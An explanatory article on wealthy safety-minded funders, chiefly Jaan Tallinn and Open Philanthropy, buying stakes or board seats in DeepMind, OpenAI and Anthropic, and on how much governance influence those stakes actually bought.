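# Buying Stakes in Frontier AI Companies to Make Them Safer: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

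## What is the idea of buying into an AI company for the sake of safety?

Since about 2011, a handful of wealthy people who believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, have helped fund its development. They bought shares in DeepMind and Anthropic and donated to OpenAI. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A safety-motivated investor is someone who buys a stake in such a company mainly to reduce the dangers of AI.

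These investors feared AI but still funded the companies building it, because they believed the companies would raise money anyway and that it mattered who provided it.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested in DeepMind and later led the first large investment in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave a grant to OpenAI. Most of its grant money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who also invested in Anthropic's first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, led Anthropic's second round months before both firms collapsed. All of them had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

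The DeepMind row in the table below follows Tallinn's own correction to a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He wrote that his fund stayed out of the first round, joined the next two, and ended with about 1%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists him as a former DeepMind director. When Anthropic's first round closed, Pokk (2021) reported in *Jaan Tallinn vedas 124 miljoni dollari suurust investeerimisringi* that Tallinn had led it. The amount and lead investor of the second round come from CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, an article on Anthropic's stock market listing.

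| Company | Year | Investor | Sum | Form | Formal rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | before the 2014 sale to Google | Tallinn's fund | about 1% of the company in the end | shares, Series B and C | board seat for Tallinn |
| OpenAI | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | grant | board seat |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, others | $124 million (whole round) | shares, Series A | Tallinn chose not to take a board seat and proposed someone else |
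| Anthropic | 2022 | Alameda Research (lead), Tallinn, others | $580 million (whole round) | shares, Series B | no votes on Bankman-Fried's shares |

### Rounds, shares and seats

A young company raises money in funding rounds, usually named Series A, Series B and so on. In each round it issues new shares and sells them to a group of investors. The lead investor usually negotiates the terms and puts in the most money. Investors mostly get preferred shares, while founders and employees own common shares. If the company fails or is sold cheaply, preferred shareholders are repaid before common shareholders receive anything. The contract often also lets preferred shareholders block certain steps, such as a sale of the company.

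Owning part of a company does not always give an investor a say in its decisions. Non-voting shares carry only a claim on the company's value. Voting rights matter chiefly because shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. An investor with a large stake or a strong bargaining position may also secure a board seat by contract, which gives it one vote among perhaps five or nine. A board observer may attend meetings but cannot vote, and directors can usually ask observers to leave during sensitive discussions. Information rights are weaker still, and entitle an investor by contract to regular accounts and budgets. They typically cover only finances, so an investor who wants to see the results of a safety test has to negotiate for that separately.

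Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' gains. Small shareholders have little power to enforce this duty. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that balance only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

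That threshold matters because stakes shrink. Dilution is the fall in an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares to others. Suppose a fund holds 5%, and the company then goes through three rounds in which newcomers buy 10%, 15% and 20% of the enlarged company. After the first of these the fund owns 5% of the remaining 90%, which is 4.5%. The next two rounds take it to about 3.8% and then to about 3.1%:

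5% × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 3.06%

The fund's percentage stake has fallen by nearly two fifths, even though it has sold nothing. It could have stayed at 5% by buying 5% of every round, if it had the contractual right and the cash. The cash soon becomes hard to find, because 5% of a $10 billion round costs $500 million.

In September 2025, Tallinn said in Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) that several funding rounds since the Series A had considerably diluted the Anthropic stake held by Metaplanet, his investment firm. Forbes now puts that stake at 1.15%, according to CzechCrunch. Forbes also estimates that he paid about $60 million for it, and at Anthropic's IPO price when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it was worth $15.6 billion. Dilution can therefore reduce an investor's voting power even as the stake becomes far more valuable, so anyone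 judging these deals has to ask whether the investor wanted votes or money.

### Where the strategy came from

Tallinn wanted a say. He had cashed in his Skype shares and, though still at the company, was looking for something to do next when, in about 2007, he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who argued that machines more intelligent than people would probably end human civilisation. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's thousand-odd articles, put them in chronological order on his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He then emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 they talked for four hours at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, near San Francisco's airport. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn recalled looking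 for flaws in the arguments and finding none. Soon after the meeting, he gave $5,000 to the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked.

The argument that convinced him starts from the fact that humans, not chimpanzees, decide what happens on Earth because humans are more capable. AI will probably become more capable than humans, and once it does, control of the future will pass to something whose aims nobody understands well.

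Tallinn then lent his name and money to institutes that study such risks, and helped set up two of them, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Alongside this philanthropy, he used his reputation and some of his money to gain access to the AI companies themselves. At DeepMind, this began when he approached its co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference. Once he had invested there, and later joined the board, it became easier to gain access to other AI companies.

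He explained his reasoning most fully on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2021, weeks before the public learned of his stake in Anthropic. He said that people who ask why he invests in something he fears assume the companies would go unfunded without him, when in fact "They will get money from others." He could still influence whose money bought stakes in the companies, and he wanted to keep out the worst kind, which he called "profit maximizing money". In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", which became the best-known wording of the idea. By then he had concluded that the plan had failed.

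Tallinn did not want to speed the companies up, so he meant to hold "just enough to have a voice", as he put it on The Cognitive Revolution. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he was always a small investor, never a major one. That fits DeepMind, where he ended with about 1%, but it is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's Series A.

### Five ways the money could help

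Displacement, in Tallinn's sense, means taking a place in a funding round that an investor indifferent to safety would otherwise have filled. If a company wants $100 million and other investors have offered $130 million, a safety-motivated investor who puts in $20 million changes the list of owners slightly but not the amount raised. If the others have offered only $90 million, the same $20 million displaces $10 million and adds $10 million that the company would not otherwise have had. Tallinn's defence covers only the displaced part.

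An investment that only displaces another investor does good only if that investor would have pushed the company towards something worse and had the rights to do so. Tallinn had reason to expect this, because venture capitalists answer to the people whose money they manage, whereas he was investing his own and could afford to give up profits. He told founders that he would never press them to accept, say, a defence contract they felt uneasy about.

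But a company with plenty of offers can pick investors who will leave it alone, so displacing one of them changes little. A company with few offers might have had to accept a domineering investor, but it is also the company that safety-minded investors are most likely to have kept going or sped up. To show that displacement worked, one would need to know which offers the company turned down, what rights those investors asked for and how they behaved elsewhere. Companies seldom publish this information. The displaced investor may also have taken the money to a rival.

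Votes are easier to check. An investor with a board seat can vote against a reckless launch or for a new chief executive. That vote matters only if it is decisive, which on a board of seven means the other six are split evenly. The director also has to learn of the danger in time and be legally free to put safety ahead of revenue, which a stated public purpose may help with. Good evidence of influence would be a recorded decision that this one vote changed. A 1% shareholding will almost never change a decision, so the board seats in the table matter more than the percentages. Tallinn gave up the power of a board seat at Anthropic. He told Manifold in April 2026 that a seat there would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at places like the Future of Life Institute. Semafor reported that he instead argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he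 trusted to represent his worries.

Tallinn mostly describes influencing companies through conversation rather than voting. He made some small investments only to have "a ticket to talk", and joked to the Future of Life Institute that he invested so that he could hang around in the companies' kitchens and discuss the dangers of AI, which he had literally done. He saw himself as a connector who had credibility both with the people worried about AI and with the people building it. This kind of persuasion works if the listener does not already agree, is free to act, and would not have heard the same thing from an employee or an academic who owned no shares. Investors' recollections are weak evidence that it worked, since people remember the conversations that seemed to go well. Much better evidence would be a company email or meeting minutes, dated soon after such a conversation, that gave it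 as the reason for a changed plan. Tallinn said on Manifold that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do.

An investor who arrives early can also help to write the company's rules: its legal form, who elects its directors, and what it commits to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. This is easiest at the beginning, when there are few owners to persuade and the founders need the money. A change made years later may need the consent of dozens of shareholders with billions at stake. But the rules have to survive later rounds, when much larger investors arrive with their own demands, and somebody has to be able to enforce them. Even if a rule survives, crediting the investor with making the company safer would require drafts showing that the investor asked for it, and an occasion when it stopped the company from doing something profitable. The investor's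 influence is especially hard to isolate at Anthropic, because the founders may have wanted the same rules anyway. According to people who spoke to Semafor, they left OpenAI partly over its lack of focus on safety.

Finally, an investor can spend any profits on safety research, advocacy for regulation, or anything else that might help. This was not part of Tallinn's stated plan. He said in 2023 that he had invested in fundamental AI research companies "not to make money", and CNBC's sources, as relayed in NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, said he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. Open Philanthropy could not have counted on profits from OpenAI either, since its grant bought no shares.

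Profits help only if the investor can sell the shares and gives the money away while there is still useful work to fund. The size of the profit also depends on the company doing well, so an investor who counts on it has a financial reason to hope that the company he was trying to restrain pulls ahead. Evidence of success would be projects that the proceeds paid for and that nobody else would have funded. Tallinn's Anthropic shares cannot have paid for any yet, because they are under a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing when earlier owners may not sell. According to CzechCrunch, it lasts several months.

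## What did early stakes in DeepMind achieve?

Jaan Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board from 23 December 2011 until 24 January 2014, when Google took over, according to the company's entry in Britain's official register (Companies House, *DeepMind Technologies Limited*). Anything he and the other early investors achieved must either have happened by then or have survived the sale.

### Who paid for DeepMind

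Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks as well as people or better. Hassabis sought money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the magazine 1843, describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded, so that he could have one minute with Thiel. DeepMind then raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

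Thiel was not investing for safety reasons. At the 2009 summit he had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the Singularity, a runaway explosion of machine intelligence, taking too long to arrive. He thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline.

Tallinn's fund invested in the second round, which seems to have taken place between late December 2011 and February 2012. According to the register, DeepMind issued new shares on 28 December 2011, five days after Tallinn became a director, and issued more in January and February 2012.

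Elon Musk's reasons were closer to Tallinn's. According to Time's *The Control Key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Hassabis told Musk that machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk concluded that Hassabis might be right and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor what it was doing.

The table gives the main owners at the time of the sale. The share counts come from a company filing, as reported in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. The percentages are calculated from those counts, and the values assume the reported price of $600 million. Tallinn's row uses his own figure of about 1%.

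| Owner | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | about $6 million |

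The three founders together owned about 31% of DeepMind, slightly more than Thiel's Founders Fund. Other investors, including the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures, held most of the rest. Founders Fund owned nearly seven times as much as Musk and Tallinn combined, so the investor with the largest stake was the one who wanted AGI to come sooner.

Tallinn's board seat gave him more say than his 1% did. From December 2011 there were five directors: the three founders, Tallinn, and Luke Nosek, who represented Founders Fund. The founders could win any vote by voting together until June 2013, when an executive called Bart Swanson became the sixth director and left them with half the seats. A DeepMind spokesperson has said that "the founders always held a board majority", but according to the register they did not hold a majority of seats in the last seven months before the sale, or for most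 of 2011, when Hassabis was the only founder among three directors. The claim could still be true if the company's articles gave the founders extra votes or the chair a casting vote. At best, Tallinn could have joined Nosek and Swanson to force a tie, and there is no sign that he ever did.

### The sale to Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, though he did not have to sell. DeepMind's accounts put its cash at £32.0 million on 31 December 2013, and Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, its second year under Google. At that rate, its cash at the end of 2013 would have lasted about seven months. DeepMind could probably have stayed independent for a good while, but as a much smaller company.

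Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind. Musk heard about Google's plan to buy it at the end of 2013 and tried to stop the deal. He and Nosek began raising money for an alternative and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had dismissed Musk's worries about AI. The effort failed, according to Time, even though Nosek was a director of DeepMind and represented its largest shareholder.

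Tallinn had much less leverage. Under Britain's Companies Act, a buyer who offers to buy a whole company and persuades the holders of 90% of the shares to accept can force the rest to sell on the same terms. Tallinn and Musk together held about 4%, too little to block a forced sale by refusing the offer. Founders Fund could have blocked one alone. Investors in start-ups usually also agree in advance to a "drag-along" clause, which lets a smaller majority force everyone else to sell. If DeepMind had one, Tallinn's refusal would have had even less effect.

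As a director he could also argue and vote. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, so pressing for safety conditions would have been easier for him than opposing a sale at a good price. It is not known whether he pressed for any. Three years later he told a reporter that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations". He may have meant only the bargaining with Google, since a director would normally see the final terms, but the remark still suggests that he did not shape the deal.

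On 24 January 2014 all six of DeepMind's directors resigned. A lawyer at Google's Californian headquarters, a company director at its Dublin office and a London solicitor replaced them that day. News of the sale to Google broke two days later. Neither side published the price, and reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Hassabis kept running DeepMind but was no longer a director.

The early investors earned a 5,000% return, according to Hodson, but lost all their rights over the company when they sold their shares. Tallinn also lost his board seat. A shareholder's votes, information rights and power to block certain decisions come with the shares, so a former shareholder cannot use them to constrain the buyer. After a sale, only separate promises by the buyer can bind it, and a former shareholder can enforce those only if the contract gives him that right.

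### The ethics board

Google did make promises, and the public first learned of one through a leak. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported it on the day the sale became known. In *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (The Guardian, January 2017), Tallinn said that, as far as he knew, Google's offer had not been the best financially. He said DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work on ethics and safety.

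Hodson also reports, citing a person familiar with the deal, that Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior London barristers drafted it. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, so that Google could not take it over on its own. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement and neither side has published it, so its terms are known only secondhand.

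The best evidence that the board ever met comes from Hassabis, who told journalists in January 2016, "We have convened our ethics board," and said that it was going very well. He added that its main purpose so far was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed. A year later, a spokesperson was still citing the time needed to bring outside experts up to speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the case for such oversight, defended the slow pace. He told The Guardian that the board was meant for long-term questions, so doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly.

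He had a point. If the panel's job was to control AGI, years without a decision do not prove that it failed, because it may not have been needed yet. Nor are they evidence that it would have worked. The agreement would also have been hard to enforce. Google now owned all of DeepMind, the other party to the agreement, and chose its legal directors. Unless the contract gave the founders or the panel rights of their own, DeepMind could have enforced it in court only if those directors had agreed to sue Google.

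DeepMind's health unit was a small test of how such arrangements hold up. Suleyman ran it, and because it handled National Health Service patients' records, he set up a separate review panel whose members were publicly known and free to speak. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had come to see the panel as window-dressing, and that Suleyman had scoffed when he asked for powers like those of a company director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak out had made for more radical governance than Bracken expected. The panel had no power over who owned the unit, and in November 2018 Google moved it into its new health division, with three days' notice to the partner hospitals. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be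 linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent.

### Trying to get out

Hassabis and Suleyman later tried to spin DeepMind out of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that they persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the plan. Lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to agree.

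The talks stayed secret until 2021, when The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reported that they were over. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises that report. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in late April 2021. From then on, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this was the 2014 panel with new members or a different body, but it was not the neutral board that Tallinn had described.

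Google had little reason to agree, since it owned all of DeepMind and was funding it. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019 alone, so Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered a year and a half of losses at that rate. In 2013 the founders had shares to withhold, money in the bank and a rival bidder, but by 2021 their main leverage over Google was the risk that Hassabis and his researchers would leave.

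In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT the previous November had turned AI into a contest for customers. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hassabis as telling Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT became popular. Hassabis said OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Google DeepMind now describes its job as producing "transformative products" as well as research, with "a holistic approach to responsibility and safety".

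### Safety under Google

Safety work continued after the merger. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in 2025. The framework sets out levels of dangerous ability, such as in hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. In April 2025 the company warned in a 145-page paper that AGI could match human skills by 2030 and could, in the worst case, "permanently destroy humanity". The same month Fortune reported that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

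DeepMind still employs people who take the danger seriously and publish on it, but Google decides when models ship and how much to disclose about them. The framework is a company policy, and Google can rewrite it without asking outside investors. People also still question Hassabis's own priorities. In March 2026, Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

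### Did the investors make a difference?

The documents establish who owned what, who sat on the board and when they left, but they don't show any investor asking for a safety measure. Tallinn has said that the ethics board helped Google win, but in that account he did not claim to have asked for it. The most detailed description of the agreement comes from an anonymous source. It is a reasonable guess that Tallinn's talks with the founders made them bargain harder for safety, since he was on the board throughout 2013.

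But the founders were already worried. Hassabis had warned Musk before Musk invested. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman pushed hardest among DeepMind's leaders for Google to accept an ethics and safety board. The founders would probably have asked for much the same thing if Tallinn had not invested.

A better case for the investors is that they gave a safety-aware founder room to act on his convictions. If Tallinn is right about the bids, DeepMind's owners turned down a higher price partly to get an ethics board, and investors who cared only about money might have fought that. But Founders Fund, the largest investor, went along even though its founder, Thiel, was impatient for AGI, so accepting Google's offer cannot have required a board full of people who feared AGI. There is also little evidence that Tallinn's fund displaced another investor. Thiel had already invested, and nobody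 has named anyone else it kept out. DeepMind probably didn't depend on Tallinn's money either, since it still had £32 million unspent at the sale.

The evidence that investors strengthened Hassabis's position is thin and comes mostly from recollection. The register gives the exact day their formal power ended. Hodson attributed the influence Hassabis kept after that to the loyalty of his researchers, whom Google did not want to lose to Facebook or Apple, and to the good publicity from DeepMind's successes, neither of which came from shareholders.

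After the sale, Musk helped found OpenAI. Tallinn offered to fund safety research there. He also met regularly with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The two knew each other through the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. According to Semafor, Tallinn never put money into OpenAI.

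## What did a $30 million grant and a board seat at OpenAI buy?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was a gift to a nonprofit, not an investment, but it was still an attempt to gain influence over a frontier developer. The attempt is unusually well documented because Open Philanthropy published its reasons. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", and that it expected these benefits to matter more than what the money paid for.

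### What the donor expected

OpenAI was little more than a year old. Musk, a group of researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had launched it in December 2015 to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and to have its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky, join OpenAI's board.

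Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), serious study of the policy problems ahead, and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if AI transformed society within about 20 years. In that case, it argued, the organisations building the technology would probably have far more influence than those that only studied its dangers. It looked for industry groups that were openly working towards transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers, and concluded that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so only OpenAI could realistically offer an outsider a board seat.

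Open Philanthropy hoped for some benefits that did not depend on changing OpenAI. It thought regular contact would teach it about the field, introduce it to leading researchers and help make safety research a respectable career. It also believed that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so working closely with an important company seemed more promising than funding one line of research.

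OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous if developers needed to keep a breakthrough secure to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected new ones, and it thought the organisations' different starting points would lead to useful discussions.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it chose OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, so two people who worked at OpenAI may have helped it get chosen. OpenAI staff also reviewed the explanation before it went online. Readers could take these ties into account, but the assessment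 was hardly independent.

Open Philanthropy said it would judge the result by asking, among other things, whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" and whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups. It was certainly right about OpenAI's importance.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm because training ever larger models cost more than donors were giving. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the new company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than thirty times the grant.

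On paper, the change made Karnofsky's seat more valuable. He was now one of the people who could dismiss the head of a well-funded company without a vote from its investors. But the company now had a large partner, as well as employees with a financial interest in its growth, and both would care a great deal about who ran it.

Around the end of 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. It would have been hard for him to stay, because a director owes loyalty to the organisation he helps to run, and his wife was building a competitor. His loyalty would have been in doubt every time the board discussed products, hiring or fundraising.

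Helen Toner joined the board the same year. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and had earlier been an analyst at Open Philanthropy. She did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, though people often describe her as Karnofsky's successor and he may well have recommended her. In its published account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said only that Karnofsky would join the board, and mentioned no right to choose his successor.

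While Karnofsky was on the board, it grew to nine members, three of them OpenAI executives. Three outside directors, including Reid Hoffman, left during 2023, and OpenAI did not replace them, leaving six. Two of the six, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Directors can only use a vote well if they know what is going on. Toner testified in 2026 that the board learned from social media about the launch of ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI a household name, the Daily Journal reported. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Directors generally have a legal right to see an organisation's records, but that right is of limited use if they do not know what to ask for.

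### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who had been chief executive since 2019. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Global News, Toner testified that one starting point was an approach from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, so the move did not start solely with the safety-minded outsiders.

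| Director | Position | On 17 November | After Altman returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | chief executive | lost his job and board seat | chief executive again, back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | president, chair of the board | lost his board seat, then resigned | president again, no board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | chief scientist | voted to dismiss Altman | lost his board seat |
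| Adam D'Angelo | head of the website Quora | voted to dismiss Altman | stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | technology entrepreneur | voted to dismiss Altman | left the board |
| Helen Toner | think-tank researcher | voted to dismiss Altman | left the board |

If Toner had sided with Altman and Brockman, the six directors would have split three to three. Tallinn never had a vote that mattered so much at DeepMind. Toner's vote helped remove the head of the leading AI company, but the decision was reversed five days later.

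The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay without him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Many of the signatories had money at stake. OpenAI paid its staff partly in claims on its future profits, and it was arranging a sale that would let them cash in some of these claims at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

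Microsoft made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman and Brockman and making clear that their colleagues could follow. It already ran the computers OpenAI trained its models on and had a licence to use the technology, so OpenAI's researchers could have moved there and continued much the same work. Other investors could not vote the directors out either, but they wanted Altman back, and OpenAI would soon need more of their money.

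The directors also handled the firing badly. They accused Altman of being less than candid but gave no public example, so employees had to decide whether to side with a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. The directors had no successor ready either, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. The first, Mira Murati, backed Altman's return.

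Even a director who cared only about OpenAI's mission had a reason to give in. The nonprofit's duty was to humanity, not to shareholders, so it could in principle have let the company collapse. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have built the same kind of models inside an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it, and the directors would have been left in control of very little.

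According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer suggested at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that Altman's own conditions for returning had included getting rid of the old board and vetting the new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Altman said that he had returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Musk alleges that Microsoft helped to engineer the outcome in order to take over the board, which no court has found. Even without such a plan, Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff was enough to bring about the outcome.

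The new board began with three members: D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This was OpenAI's own summary of a report it never published in full. If the summary is right, the nonprofit's most dramatic use of its power was not an attempt to stop something dangerous. Toner complained that the board could not oversee a chief executive who kept things from it, which also matters for safety.

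### Was the grant a mistake?

Karnofsky defended the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview from before the crisis. He accepted that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but not that OpenAI had been a negative force. He guessed that without OpenAI, some other company would be doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He also judged the grant separately from whether OpenAI was good for the world, since much of the point was to be "part of their early decision making". He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

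Karnofsky's marriage to a co-founder of Anthropic gave him little reason to flatter OpenAI, but he had an obvious reason to defend his own decision. It is now harder to call him independent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he joined Anthropic in 2025, and his wife's role there gives him a big financial stake in its success.

Others defend the grant by arguing that there was almost no chance OpenAI would have failed without the $30 million. Its founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion and could have given more if Open Philanthropy had not, or OpenAI could have set up its for-profit arm somewhat earlier. One objection is that the results of this kind of research are hard to predict. An extra $30 million pays for more experiments before the money runs out, and one of those may impress a big investor. Defenders reply that OpenAI would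 not have needed a $1 billion investor at that point, only enough money to keep going until the next good result.

But Open Philanthropy's grant was about four-fifths of the $38 million that Musk, OpenAI's best-known early donor, gave in all. Pledged money also can't be spent until it is paid. The defenders are probably right that OpenAI would have survived without the grant, but it is much harder to believe that the money made no difference.

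The argument also weakens one of Karnofsky's. If OpenAI would have existed without the grant, the grant can't be credited with OpenAI being more interested in safety than a hypothetical replacement. The case for the grant then rests on the board seat.

It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky raised safety and governance in the boardroom and urged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Supporters have claimed that this led to real changes that confidentiality agreements stop anyone from describing, which may be true but cannot be checked. The change most plausibly due to the seat is the 2019 structure, because Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI designed it and kept the for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. If he insisted on that control, he may have shaped what followed. But OpenAI was already a charity, and its lawyers would have had their own reasons to keep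 the charity in charge, so without minutes or emails we can only guess how much credit he deserves.

Critics say that Open Philanthropy gave up the seat too easily. They argue that in 2017, when OpenAI wanted its money, it should have asked for a written right to nominate a director for as long as OpenAI existed. Instead the arrangement seems to have rested on goodwill. When Karnofsky left, the other directors could replace him with anyone, and after Altman's return nobody was obliged to appoint someone who shared Toner's concerns.

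Open Philanthropy may not have been able to get a stronger contract, though. By 2021 its main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI would have had good grounds to object to a nomination right that effectively belonged to a rival's shareholder. A permanent seat would also have carried only one vote among several. In November 2023 the safety-minded directors had enough votes to remove Altman, but he returned anyway. A contract might have let Open Philanthropy keep someone on the board afterwards, which would have been worth something, but it would not have prevented Altman's return.

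### Musk's donations and lawsuit

Musk gave slightly more than Open Philanthropy, had more say at the start, and left in 2018. His aims are disputed. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

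Musk sued in 2024, a year after founding his own AI company, xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by building a profit-making business on donated money. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion back to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the company's restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI's lawyers answered that the company had not promised to remain a nonprofit in return for his gifts, and that he had himself pressed for a for-profit company when he thought he could control it.

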